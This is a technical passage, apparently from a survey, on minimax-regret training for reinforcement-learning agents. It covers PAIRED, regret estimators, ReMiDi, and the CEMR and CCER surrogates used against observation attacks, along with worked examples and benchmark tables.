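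The same policy is a trap for minimax regret. The lowest possible cost is 0.1 in both environments, so regret is the cost minus 0.1. Always taking action 2 has a maximum regret of 0.405, even though always taking action 1 would reduce it to zero. If the agent increases the probability of action 1 equally in both rooms, its maximum regret first rises to about 1.84 and then falls to zero. Li's earlier trap is also a trap for minimax regret, with a maximum regret of 1 where zero is possible.

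Kitamura and colleagues identified the mistakes in the earlier proofs, including one in a paper that Kitamura had co-written. That proof treated the smallest gradient among the tied worst cases as if it were the smallest weighted average of them. If the gradients are $-1$ and $+1$, the smallest has size 1, but their equally weighted average is zero. In the first example, the gradients cancel in this way at the best policy ($q=6/7$), but in the trap they also cancel at a bad policy, where the learner can settle.

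A better algorithm might avoid this trap, but none can efficiently avoid all such traps unless P equals NP. Kitamura and colleagues prove that with a finite list of possible transitions, even approximating the answer can be hard. At a discount factor of 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, no policy's total cost can exceed 10, yet finding a policy within 3.6 of the best worst-case cost is NP-hard. In these problems, the designer can quickly compute each policy's worst case and its gradient, so the difficulty doesn't come from finding the worst case.

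Li proved that exact optimisation is NP-hard with only two environments, even if the policy may randomise. The proof uses the problem of dividing a set of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For each number, the agent chooses the environment in which it would incur that number as a cost, and a second choice penalises it for randomising. With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the best policy incurs a cost of 3 in one environment and $1+2$ in the other. The lowest possible cost in each environment is zero, so regret equals cost and the result also applies to minimax regret.

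### When the gradient does lead to the best policy

Kitamura and colleagues also give conditions that rule out traps in worst-case value. It is enough for every policy to have a single set of worst-case transition probabilities. It is also enough for one of the worst environments to have the highest cost-to-go for every action in every state, because a change that helps there then helps in all of them. This second condition holds when the unknown transition probabilities of each state-action pair vary independently. Backward planning also works under the weaker condition of s-rectangularity, but whether gradient descent does is an open question. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it does, and Li sketches a possible proof.

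These guarantees are weak in practice. The number of updates in the theorem grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 16 times as many updates, compared with twice as many for an ordinary MDP. The bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ at a discount factor of 0.99. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove much faster convergence, with the error shrinking by a constant fraction per update. They acknowledge the counterexamples and add assumptions, including a limit on how far the adversary's transition probabilities may move between updates.

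Less of this theory applies to regret. The results in the table assume that the designer finds the exact worst case every time, that the agent sees the true state and can start in any state, and that the policy stores a separate probability for each action in each state.

| Unknown quantities | Gradient descent on worst-case value | Gradient descent on maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
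| Transitions, independent for each state-action pair | Finds the best policy | Proof doesn't carry over |
| Transitions, s-rectangular | Open | Proof doesn't carry over |
| Transitions from a finite list | Can get stuck | Can get stuck |

When only the rewards are unknown, maximum regret is a convex function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Kitamura and colleagues prove that such objectives have no suboptimal points where gradient descent can get stuck. Finding the worst rewards may still be NP-hard, as Xu and Mannor showed.

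With independent transitions, the proof for worst-case value relies on a single environment that is worst everywhere at once. Regret may have no such environment, because making the agent's route worse can also make the comparator worse.

Observation attacks don't fit in the table because the agent doesn't see the true state. McMahan and colleagues cite a hardness result for a single fixed attack of this kind, which means that no gradient method can always succeed quickly against observation attacks unless P equals NP.

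For neural networks, the best available result on regret promises only a stationary point. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, study agents that train on levels chosen by an adversary. Their adversary assigns a probability $y_u$ to each level on a finite list, and it earns a bonus for spreading its choices:

$$\max_{y}\left[\sum_u y_u\,\mathrm{reg}(\pi,u)-\alpha\sum_u y_u\log y_u\right]$$

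The bonus, whose size depends on $\alpha$, smooths the kinks. In the two-environment example with $\alpha=0.1$, a learner with a fixed step size of 0.02 now settles at $q=0.883$ instead of oscillating. At that point, the adversary gives A a probability of 1/7 and the two slopes cancel. The maximum regret there is 0.883, about 0.026 above the minimum. With $\alpha=0.01$, the excess is ten times smaller, but the learner settles only if the step size is below about 0.003.

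Monette and colleagues prove that if the adversary learns much faster than the agent, then for any $\varepsilon$, training reaches a policy whose gradient is smaller than $\varepsilon$ within a number of updates that grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$. The theorem requires smooth networks and a minimum probability for every action and level. It doesn't rule out traps like the one with the costly room. In their experiments, they use a different policy-gradient algorithm and usually keep replacing levels on the list because this works better. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the agents they tested.

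## Training against a learned adversary with estimated regret

The gradient step in the previous section requires the environment with the most regret. Finding it can require computing the best policy for each candidate environment, which is impractical for mazes because there are too many possible layouts. In unsupervised environment design, one learner proposes environments and a second learner trains in them. An estimate of the second learner's regret usually guides the proposals.

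*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced the idea of training an agent against a learned adversary that maximises estimated regret. The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of a maze's walls, and each setting of these parameters is a level. Levels picked at random mostly contain scattered blocks that an agent can easily walk around. An adversary that minimises the agent's return tends to wall off the goal, which teaches the agent nothing. But no policy can reach a walled-off goal, so that level has zero regret, and an adversary that maximises regret is not rewarded for proposing it.

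### PAIRED

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent they want to use, the antagonist is a second agent that supplies the comparator, and the generator builds the levels. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator places the start, the goal and the obstacles one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
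4. The generator and the antagonist adjust their parameters to raise this estimate, and the protagonist adjusts its parameters to lower it.

If a quick success earns more than a slow one, the estimate is largest on the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. The levels therefore start easy and get harder as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes, with 50 attempts at each. PAIRED's protagonist solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. An agent trained against a return-minimising generator solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and an agent trained on random levels solved neither.

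PAIRED avoids all three obstacles. The generator searches for bad levels, so nobody has to list them. The protagonist learns from ordinary returns within each level, so nothing has to store or combine regrets step by step. Estimating the protagonist's gradient requires runs only in the levels the generator proposes. But the designer no longer knows whether the generator has found the worst level, or whether the antagonist's policy is close to the best one for that level.

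Using the antagonist's highest return can also overestimate regret if levels involve chance. Suppose a level gives a return of 1 or 0 on a coin toss, whatever the agent does. Every policy averages 0.5 and has no regret, but at least one of the antagonist's runs will probably return 1, which makes the estimated regret about 0.5.

### A guarantee that holds only at equilibrium

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if no learner can do better by changing alone and if the generator and antagonist can't do better by changing together.

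Without the second, joint condition, Dennis and colleagues could show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is poor. Suppose there are two solvable mazes. Both agents solve the first, neither solves the second, and the generator always proposes the first. The generator can't raise the estimated regret by switching mazes, because both agents fail the second one. The antagonist gains nothing by learning the second maze, because the generator never proposes it. No learner can improve alone, yet the protagonist's true regret in the second maze is as large as it can be.

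Training may not reach an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues point out that the proof assumes a finite table of deterministic policies, while PAIRED trains neural networks with stochastic policies. The resulting objective is neither convex for the protagonist nor concave for the generator, and gradient training on such objectives is often unstable. Their own method, described earlier, avoids the non-concavity because its adversary is a list of probabilities instead of a network.

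At an equilibrium, a minimax-regret policy succeeds in every solvable level if some policy can do so and rewards clearly separate success from failure. Suppose failures earn 0 and successes earn between 0.9 and 1. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level then has a regret of at most 0.1, while a policy that fails one has a regret of at least 0.9 there, so the second policy can't be minimax-regret. The general theorem requires the gap between the rewards for success and failure to be larger than the range of rewards within either class. The standard maze reward doesn't meet this condition, because it falls from nearly 1 for a quick success to 0.1 for the slowest.

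### Estimating regret without an antagonist

Methods in this field approximate regret because finding the optimal policy is intractable (*Beyond Fixed Tasks*, 2025). Simple mazes are an exception, since a program can compute the best return directly. PAIRED trains an antagonist to estimate regret, while several later methods estimate it from the agent's own runs.

One of these, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), has no trained generator either. It samples random levels, scores each by estimated regret, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for the agent to practise on. A variant called ACCEL also makes small random changes to levels in the buffer. Both avoid the three obstacles the same way PAIRED does, but they can find a bad level only by chance or through a series of lucky changes.

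The two usual scores rely on the agent's value network, which predicts the return $\hat V(s_t)$ from each state. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, $R_{\max}$, as the comparator:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_t\left(R_{\max}-\hat V(s_t)\right)$$

Positive value loss (PVL) measures how far returns exceed the network's predictions:

$$\mathrm{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_t\max\left(0,\ \sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k\right),\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma\hat V(s_{k+1})-\hat V(s_k)$$

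Here $T$ is the length of the run, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later surprises. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$, the inner sum is the return over the rest of the run minus the prediction.

To see what these scores measure, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and its chance of success stays the same until its last step. The table gives the average scores for three solvable levels, first with accurate predictions and then with a network that can't distinguish the levels and always predicts 0.6.

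| Success rate | True regret | MaxMC, accurate | PVL, accurate | MaxMC, always 0.6 | PVL, always 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Even with accurate predictions, both scores are zero on the level with the most regret, because the agent has never seen a success there. With the poor predictions, both scores are highest, or tied for highest, on the level the agent has already mastered.

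### How well the estimates track regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in practice in *No Regrets*. They took an agent trained with PLR to steer a simulated robot around obstacles, using only distance sensors and the direction of the goal, and scored 2,500 levels spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate but had no correlation with learnability, which they define as $p(1-p)$ for success rate $p$ and which is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability but was so noisy that many mastered levels also got high scores. They suspect the value network is the cause, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings for the network to predict its return.

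These correlations come from one agent on one task, but a second test supports the same explanation. Rutherford and colleagues gave one method the exact failure rate, $1-p$, as its score and restricted it to solvable levels, where this is close to true regret. They then sampled 10,000 solvable levels for each method, found the ones its agent did worst on, and tested the agent on those again. The method with the near-exact regret score performed well, which suggests that the problem is the estimates rather than regret itself. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same method did badly, since unsolvable levels have a failure rate of 1 but no regret.

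The paper's own method, Sampling for Learnability, scores levels by learnability instead of regret. By default, it tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 that score highest. For the next 50 updates, half of the agent's training levels come from this set and half are random. The method beat PLR and ACCEL on the worst levels in the robot task, and only the near-exact regret score matched it.

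Learnability can be computed without a comparator, but a high score does not imply high regret. Levels with success rates of 10% and 90% have the same learnability, 0.09, although their regrets are about 0.9 and 0.1. A solvable level that the agent always fails scores zero. The method also needs many extra runs, and it applies only to levels without randomness that end in clear success or failure.

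Monette and colleagues found that whether regret or learnability is the better score depends on the task. In simple mazes, where they could compute exact regret, their method with regret did much better on its worst levels than any other method tested. In XLand-Minigrid, a more varied set of grid tasks, their method clearly beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. Using learnability departs even further from the assumptions of their convergence theorem, because a level's learnability can rise as the agent improves, so the adversary's gain is no longer the agent's loss.

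### Newer estimates

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to PVL. It trains a separate network to predict what the agent will observe next, and counts a level as harder when those predictions are poor. The reasoning is that regret depends partly on the value of future states, which an agent can misjudge if it doesn't know where its actions lead. TRACED also favours levels that seem to help the agent on other levels. In maze tests, it solved 22% more than ACCEL after the same number of updates and took only 6% longer to train. This shows that the score produces a useful curriculum, but not that the score is close to regret. In a level with random events, prediction errors can stay high even when the agent plays perfectly.

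*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret with a different score, called maximised negative advantage. Suppose the value network predicts a return of 0.6 at the start of a run and 0.9 later, but the agent then fails. If the level has no randomness and the predictions are accurate, another policy could repeat the same moves up to the later point and then continue as the agent normally would, earning 0.9 on average. The agent's regret is therefore at least 0.3, even though it never reached the goal in this run. The score averages a version of this gap over the whole run.

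However, the value network can overestimate returns, which would give impossible levels a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This also removes solvable levels that the agent can't solve yet, where true regret is highest. Even so, replacing PVL or MaxMC with their score consistently improved the methods they tested.

They also returned to a trained generator, because random sampling rarely finds the difficult levels in a large environment. In one of their mazes, the agent sometimes has to fetch a key before it can reach the goal, but most random layouts leave another route open. Their generator builds each part of a level only when the agent first sees it, so it gets feedback throughout the run instead of a single score at the end. Its advantage over other methods grew with the size of the maze. However, it can react to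 the agent's moves, for example by putting the goal in whichever corridor the agent didn't choose, which gives it more power than nature has in the minimax-regret problem.

### When maximum regret can't fall any further

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) showed that training can stall even when regret is exact rather than estimated. Suppose some levels are T-shaped mazes with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm, and it earns 1 for choosing the right one and −1 for the wrong one. Its best option is to guess at random, which earns 0 on average. An agent that knew the level would earn 1, so the regret is 1 in both versions of the T-maze. The other levels are ordinary mazes that pay at most 0.9, so their regret is never above 0.9.

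Once the agent guesses evenly in the T-mazes, its maximum regret can't fall any further. An adversary that maximises regret will keep proposing T-mazes, so the agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes. It could learn to solve them without doing worse in the T-mazes, because the two kinds of level look different. But this wouldn't lower its maximum regret, so its policy is minimax-regret whether it solves every ordinary maze or none.

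Beukman and colleagues refine the objective to break such ties. Their method, ReMiDi, first finds a minimax-regret policy. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the levels the adversary used, removes those levels, and minimises the largest regret over the rest. It repeats this until no levels remain. They prove that each round leaves the overall maximum regret unchanged and never raises the largest regret among the remaining levels. The final policy may still not be optimal on later levels, because earlier rounds fixed some of its behaviour.

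One test of ReMiDi used a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for choosing it and −1 otherwise. In the others the answer is hidden and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing uniformly at random when the answer is hidden earns about −9.7 on average, compared with a best possible 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, even the worst choice has a regret of only 2. PLR with exact regret therefore trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. After training, both methods chose correctly about 1.6% of the time when the answer was hidden, which is the best possible rate. When it was visible, ReMiDi always chose the correct lever, while PLR's choices were effectively random.

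A robotics test had the same structure. In some levels, a simulated robot had to walk forward while its actions were distorted. In others, it had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The table gives the average scores for walking without distortion.

| Robot | PLR | PLR with lowest return as the score | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ant* | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| *Half-Cheetah* | −19 | −16 | 321 |
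| *Hopper* | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| *Walker* | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to make training stall. They say stalling has not been a major problem on many earlier benchmarks, where one policy can often do well on every level, so maximum regret can keep falling. Inaccurate regret estimates may also have hidden the problem, because they stop the adversary from settling on the levels with the highest regret. More accurate estimates could therefore make stalling more common.

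ReMiDi avoids the three obstacles the same way as the method it uses in each round, which was PLR in most of these tests. It also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have arisen in an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their tests, but that may be impractical elsewhere. In the larger tests, they ran only a few rounds and used one network for all of them, so the network preserved its earlier behaviour only approximately.

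### Unknown partners

The unknown part of an environment can also be another agent. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) trains an agent to cooperate with partners it hasn't met. Each possible set of partners is treated as an environment, and an adversary assigns each set a probability. At every update, the agent moves up the gradient of its average return, and the adversary shifts probability toward the sets of partners with which the agent has the most regret.

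The method builds on *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023). The paper shows that letting nature pick a probability distribution over environments instead of a single environment doesn't change the minimax regret, because an average of regrets can't exceed the largest one. It also shows that, for a finite set of environments, it makes no difference whether the agent or nature commits first, as long as the agent can use memory and choose actions at random.

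Villin and colleagues first used a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they could calculate everything exactly. In each round, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. They trained the agent with nine fixed partners and a copy of itself, then tested it with 512 variations on those partners.

| Training objective | Average score, training | Worst score, training | Maximum regret, training | Maximum regret, test |
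|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 4.35 |
| Average over partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 5.63 |

Always defecting guarantees a score of 3. But two copies that always defect earn 3 each when they could each have earned 12 by cooperating, so the regret is 9. The maximin agent mostly defected, and its worst score and maximum regret match these figures. The minimax-regret agent had a slightly lower worst score but less than half the maximin agent's maximum regret.

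This approach handles the first obstacle by using a finite list of partners. Villin and colleagues bound how much the maximum regret can rise with partners that aren't on the list but behave similarly to those that are. In this game, the bound is 22.5, which is more than the highest possible score of 15, but the measured rise was 0.56. The agent follows an ordinary policy gradient averaged over the listed partners, so the other two obstacles don't arise.

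The comparator takes the most computation because each partner needs its own best response. Villin and colleagues could calculate these responses exactly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a cooking game they had to train a separate network for each partner. The table gives the maximum regret, averaged over two kitchens, with standard errors from three training runs.

| Training objective | Training partners | New partners | Partners from the *Melting Pot* benchmark |
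|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 266 ± 8 | 266 ± 10 | 118 ± 7 |
| Minimax regret | 231 ± 28 | 248 ± 28 | 187 ± 13 |
| Average over partners | 358 ± 16 | 327 ± 14 | 228 ± 6 |

Training for minimax regret reduced maximum regret only slightly compared with maximin on the first two sets, and the difference on new partners was well within the errors. On the third set, the maximin agent had much lower regret. It also had the highest average score on all three sets. Villin and colleagues suggest that their estimated best responses were too inaccurate. Each best response took 10 million training steps. Each kitchen needed eleven, one for each of the ten partners and one for a copy of the agent, so the best responses took 110 million steps per kitchen, compared with 40 million for the agent itself.

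## Replacing regret with a quantity that adds up step by step

PAIRED and its successors keep regret as the goal and estimate it. Another approach replaces regret with a goal that standard algorithms can handle. The designer gives every action a penalty that a program can compute without planning ahead, and trains the agent to keep the sum of these penalties low. Value iteration and policy gradients both work on such a sum, but a policy with a low sum may still have high maximum regret.

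### Comparing immediate rewards

For uncertain MDPs, Ahmed and colleagues proposed a surrogate in 2013 that they later named cumulative expected myopic regret (CEMR). In a single environment it is

$$\mathrm{cemr}(s,\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left[\max_{a'}R(s,a')-R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{cemr}(s',\pi)\right].$$

The penalty for an action is the best immediate reward available in that state minus the action's immediate reward. If the problem uses costs instead of rewards, the penalty is the action's immediate cost minus the lowest immediate cost available in that state.

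The regret Bellman equation of Rigter and colleagues has the same form, but its gaps also include the best cost from the next state. That term caused an error in their algorithm by letting nature use the same parameter twice. CEMR's penalty depends only on the rewards in the current state. If the uncertainty is independent across states and time steps, nature can choose separately at each one, and backward planning finds the policy with the smallest maximum CEMR. For every state and time step, the planner solves a small linear program with one variable per action. If the uncertainty is not independent, the planner needs a mixed-integer program again.

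The simplification can lead to bad choices even when the driver knows every cost. Suppose one road is free at first but leads to a stretch that costs 10, with no way to turn off. A second road costs 1 in all. The first road has no penalty at the start, and none later because the driver has no alternative there. The second has a penalty of 1. Minimising CEMR therefore selects the first road, which has a regret of 9.

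Adding up the penalties shows what has happened to the comparator:

$$\mathrm{cemr}(s_0,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\max_{a}R(s_t,a)\right]-V^{\pi}(s_0)$$

The first term adds up the best immediate rewards in the states that the policy itself visits. A policy can therefore lower its CEMR by staying in states where even the best immediate reward is small. Ahmed and colleagues give an example with three cells in a row and a reward only in the third. An agent that never leaves the first cell and an agent that walks to the reward both have a CEMR of zero, so minimising CEMR does not favour the second agent.

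In 2013, Ahmed and colleagues stated that CEMR could never exceed regret. The road that costs 1 is a counterexample, since its CEMR is 1 and its regret is 0. In 2017, they replaced the claim with bounds in both directions and noted that CEMR is neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret. The possible difference between CEMR and regret grows with the number of steps and with how much the best immediate reward varies between states. If that reward is the same in every state, CEMR equals regret, because an agent that always takes the best immediate reward does as well as possible.

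### CEMR in tests

Ahmed and colleagues tested CEMR on an inventory problem in which a manager orders stock each period without knowing the demand. Demand is independent across periods, so backward planning applies. The table gives the maximum regret on 250 test environments and the computing time.

| Largest inventory | CEMR | Mixed-integer program, random policies | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
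| 10 | 0.603 in 0.7 s | 0.626 in 802 s | 0.519 in 18 s |
| 20 | 1.278 in 6 s | 1.236 in 3,281 s | 1.087 in 51 s |
| 30 | 1.868 in 24 s | 2.010 at the one-hour limit | 1.756 in 124 s |

CEMR was by far the fastest method and did about as well as the program that minimised regret itself, though the local search had lower regret. The problem probably suits CEMR, because a manager who can order again next period mostly has to order well for the current one.

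CEMR did much worse in the tests by Rigter and colleagues, where it was the "earlier approximation" that their own algorithm easily beat. They also extended CEMR to options lasting several steps. Going from one step to three lowered its relative maximum regret from 0.840 to 0.521 in disaster rescue and from 0.813 to 0.696 in the glider problems. In the medical problems it fell only from 0.906 to 0.880, and every simple method they tried did better.

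Rigter and colleagues attribute the poor results to comparing actions only with local alternatives. The medical problems are an extreme case because their only cost depends on the patient's health on the last day. Before then, a harmful treatment has no higher immediate cost than a good one, so one-step CEMR adds no penalty for choosing it.

### Comparing rewards in nearby states

The surrogate for observation attacks is cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER), which Belaire and colleagues define as

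$$\delta^{\pi}(z)=d(z,\pi(z))+\gamma\sum_{z'}T(z'\mid z,\pi(z))\,\delta^{\pi}(z'),$$

$$d(z,a)=R(z,a)-\min_{s\in N(z)}R(s,a).$$

The agent observes $z$ and takes action $a$. If $z$ is the true state, the agent earns $R(z,a)$. If the true state is another one in the neighbourhood, it may earn less, and the penalty $d$ is the largest possible drop in immediate reward. The penalty for driving forward is small on an open road, where the reward is about the same at any nearby position, but large close behind another vehicle, where the neighbourhood may include a collision. An agent that minimises CCER should therefore keep its distance from other vehicles.

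The formula contains no adversary policy. The minimum covers only the states near the current observation, and the transition to the next state treats that observation as the true state. CCER is therefore the expected total cost of an ordinary MDP in which taking action $a$ at $z$ has cost $d(z,a)$.

This gives CCER optimal substructure, as with any expected cost. The weights on the later CCER are never negative, so a continuation with lower CCER can't raise the total.

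The gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with the total penalty of a run, $D(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t d(z_t,a_t)$, in place of its total reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\delta^{\pi_\theta}(z_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[D(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid z_t)\right].$$

The penalty $d(z,a)$ doesn't depend on the parameters $\theta$, so the minimum inside it doesn't make optimisation harder. In the earlier task with five possible readings at each of ten steps, the adversary could choose from nearly ten million sequences. With this penalty, the agent compares only five rewards at each step, or 50 per run, and needs no simulated attacks.

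In practice, Belaire and colleagues sampled ten states from each neighbourhood, which they found sufficient after trying between two and twenty. If a sample misses the lowest reward, the penalty is too small. The agent also needs the rewards it would have earned in states it isn't in, and one of their methods trains an extra network to estimate them.

### What CCER leaves out

Suppose a car is approaching a bend and the adversary can make a right-hand bend look like a left-hand one. Steering left gives an immediate reward of zero at either bend. It keeps the car on the road at the left-hand bend, but at the right-hand bend it leads to a crash one step later, with a reward of −100. When the policy sees a left-hand bend and steers left, the penalty is zero because the immediate rewards are equal. CCER then continues from the safe road beyond the left-hand bend, so it remains zero, although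 the true regret is 100, ignoring discounting.

CCER can also be too high. Suppose an agent moves through a corridor of ten cells and earns 1 for each step forward. Each cell has a neighbouring state that the agent can never enter, where a step forward would earn nothing. A policy that always moves forward is unaffected by false observations, so its regret is zero if the first observation is true. Its CCER is 10, because an unreachable state adds a penalty of 1 at every step.

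The corridor also shows that CCER, unlike the original definition of regret, doesn't automatically favour policies that ignore their observations. But it does favour other useless policies. For example, a parked car may have a CCER of zero if nothing in its neighbourhood changes the reward for staying still. Belaire and colleagues prove the two properties derived above, but don't bound the difference between CCER and regret.

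Other surrogates have such a bound. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SA-Reg, a method from Zhang and colleagues that penalises their upper bound on the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance. As noted earlier, though, that bound is very loose, and penalising it favours acting alike in neighbouring states.

### Three ways to train with CCER

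RAD-DRN uses CCER's optimal substructure, which answers the second obstacle. It trains three networks:

1. The first learns the CCER of each action, much as deep Q-learning learns the value of each action. It updates its estimate from the current penalty plus the lowest estimated CCER at the next observation.
2. The second is an ordinary Q-learning network that estimates value.
3. The third chooses between the first network's safest action and the second network's most valuable one. It trains for 500 episodes without attacks to maximise $V^{\pi}-\beta\,\delta^{\pi}$, where $\beta$ sets the weight on caution.

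Belaire and colleagues added the third network because minimising CCER alone could make the agent too cautious when nobody was attacking it.

RAD-PPO addresses the third obstacle by using the gradient. It builds on PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The agent runs its current policy without attacks, adds up the penalties, and raises the probability of actions that lead to less CCER than the policy's average. The published formulas contain only CCER, with no separate term for reward. An agent trained on these formulas alone would have no incentive to score points, so RAD-PPO's high scores suggest that the program also uses the reward in some way.

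Both methods avoid the first obstacle by taking a minimum over nearby states, without considering whole adversary policies. RAD-CHT instead prepares a short list of adversaries, using an idea from economics in which each player assumes that the others reason less deeply. It trains agents and adversaries in levels:

1. At level 0, both the agent and the adversary act at random.
2. At level 1, a new agent trains against the random adversary, and a new adversary learns to lower the random agent's return.
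3. At each later level $k$, both train against a mixture of all the earlier levels, weighted by a Poisson distribution with mean $k-1$.

At level 3, for example, the weights on levels 0, 1 and 2 are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The agent's penalty is the reward for its action if the observation is true, minus the average reward in the true states that the listed adversaries could have disguised as that observation. RAD-CHT resembles the double oracle methods, except that it fixes the weights in advance instead of computing the mixture that is worst for the agent. It therefore minimises an average over its adversaries and gives no guarantee against the worst of them.

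### Scores under attack

Belaire and colleagues tested the three methods in driving simulations, Atari games and simulated robots, with 50 random seeds per test. For the driving tasks and games, they used Q-learning to train a separate adversary against each finished agent. They also used PGD, an attack that follows the gradients of the agent's network to find a small distortion that changes its action. The table gives average scores on a straight motorway.

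| Method | No attack | Learned attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 24.91 | 3.68 | 15.71 |
| CARRL | 24.40 | 4.86 | 12.43 |
| RADIAL | 28.55 | 2.42 | 14.97 |
| WocaR | 21.49 | 6.15 | 6.19 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.85 | 22.65 | 18.80 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.01 | 20.59 | 20.02 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.83 | 21.10 | 21.48 |

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that RADIAL, a defence, minimises an upper bound on the ordinary training loss under false observations. RADIAL had the highest score without an attack and the lowest under the learned attack.

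A smaller test suggests why. Belaire and colleagues attempted six to eight attacks at chosen moments on the same road, where every method scored about 22 when not attacked. The attacks changed RADIAL's action only 5% of the time but cut its score to 4.16, while RAD-CHT still scored 20.1 even though its action changed 60% of the time. This fits the idea behind CCER, that an agent can be safer by avoiding states where a wrong action does a lot of harm than by trying to stop every attack from changing its action.

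The differences were smaller on the simulated robots. On *Hopper*, under the attack that causes the largest change in action at each step (MAD), RAD-CHT scored 2,910, RAD-PPO 2,783, RADIAL 2,401 and WocaR 1,510. RAD-CHT led RADIAL by 509 points, but its scores had a standard deviation of 699. Under PGD it scored 3,055, slightly below RADIAL's 3,070.

Belaire and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that all three methods beat every other robust method in all four driving tasks. At the roundabout, CARRL scored 9.75 under the learned attack, while the best of the three, RAD-DRN, scored 9.33. At the intersection, RAD-CHT scored about 4.5 in every condition, compared with at least 9.68 for RAD-DRN. RAD-CHT had almost no regret there under the definition that compares a policy with its own unattacked score, because it did nearly as badly without an attack as with one.

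RAD-DRN was also weak at *Pong*, where it scored 14 under both attacks, while WocaR scored 18.7 and 20. Belaire and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards. A player loses a point only some time after making a bad move, so the penalty is zero at most steps, just as it was for the car at the bend. RAD-PPO used the same surrogate but scored 20.1 and 20.8, which they attribute to PPO. But ordinary PPO scored −20 and −19, so PPO alone can't explain the result.

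### Replacing the minimum with a belief

In their later paper with Sinha, Belaire and colleagues replace the worst nearby state with a belief $b$, a probability for each state that could lie behind the observation $z$. They call the agent's value if $z$ is true, minus its value under attack given the belief, the adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE). Like regret, ACoE is hard to optimise directly, so they use another sum of penalties, C-ACoE. The penalty at each step is

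$$R(z,a)-\sum_{s}b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

Computing an exact belief about the true state would require a model of the environment and knowledge of the adversary. Two methods, A2B and A3B, therefore estimate it from the agent's policy. A2B gives more weight to states in which the agent would have acted very differently, since an adversary gains most by disguising those. A3B also accounts for what else the adversary could have done. For each possible true state, it simulates a strong attack and compares the resulting change in the agent's behaviour with the change caused by the actual observation.

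For example, suppose two states could be the true one. In the first, the observation changes the agent's behaviour by 1.9 units and the strongest attack would change it by 2, a ratio of 0.95. In the second, the figures are 1 and 4, a ratio of 0.25. The adversary would have had a much better option in the second state, so the first is more likely. A3B turns the ratios into weights of about 67% and 33%.

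Belaire and colleagues prove that C-ACoE satisfies a Bellman equation, so standard algorithms can again minimise it. The equation treats the belief as fixed, but A2B and A3B compute the belief from the policy's own behaviour in neighbouring states. The penalties therefore change as the policy learns, so the proof doesn't show that training will find the best policy.

They also bound the error of the surrogate:

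$$\left|\mathrm{ACoE}-\text{C-ACoE}\right|\le\frac{\gamma K\,\Xi}{1-\gamma}$$

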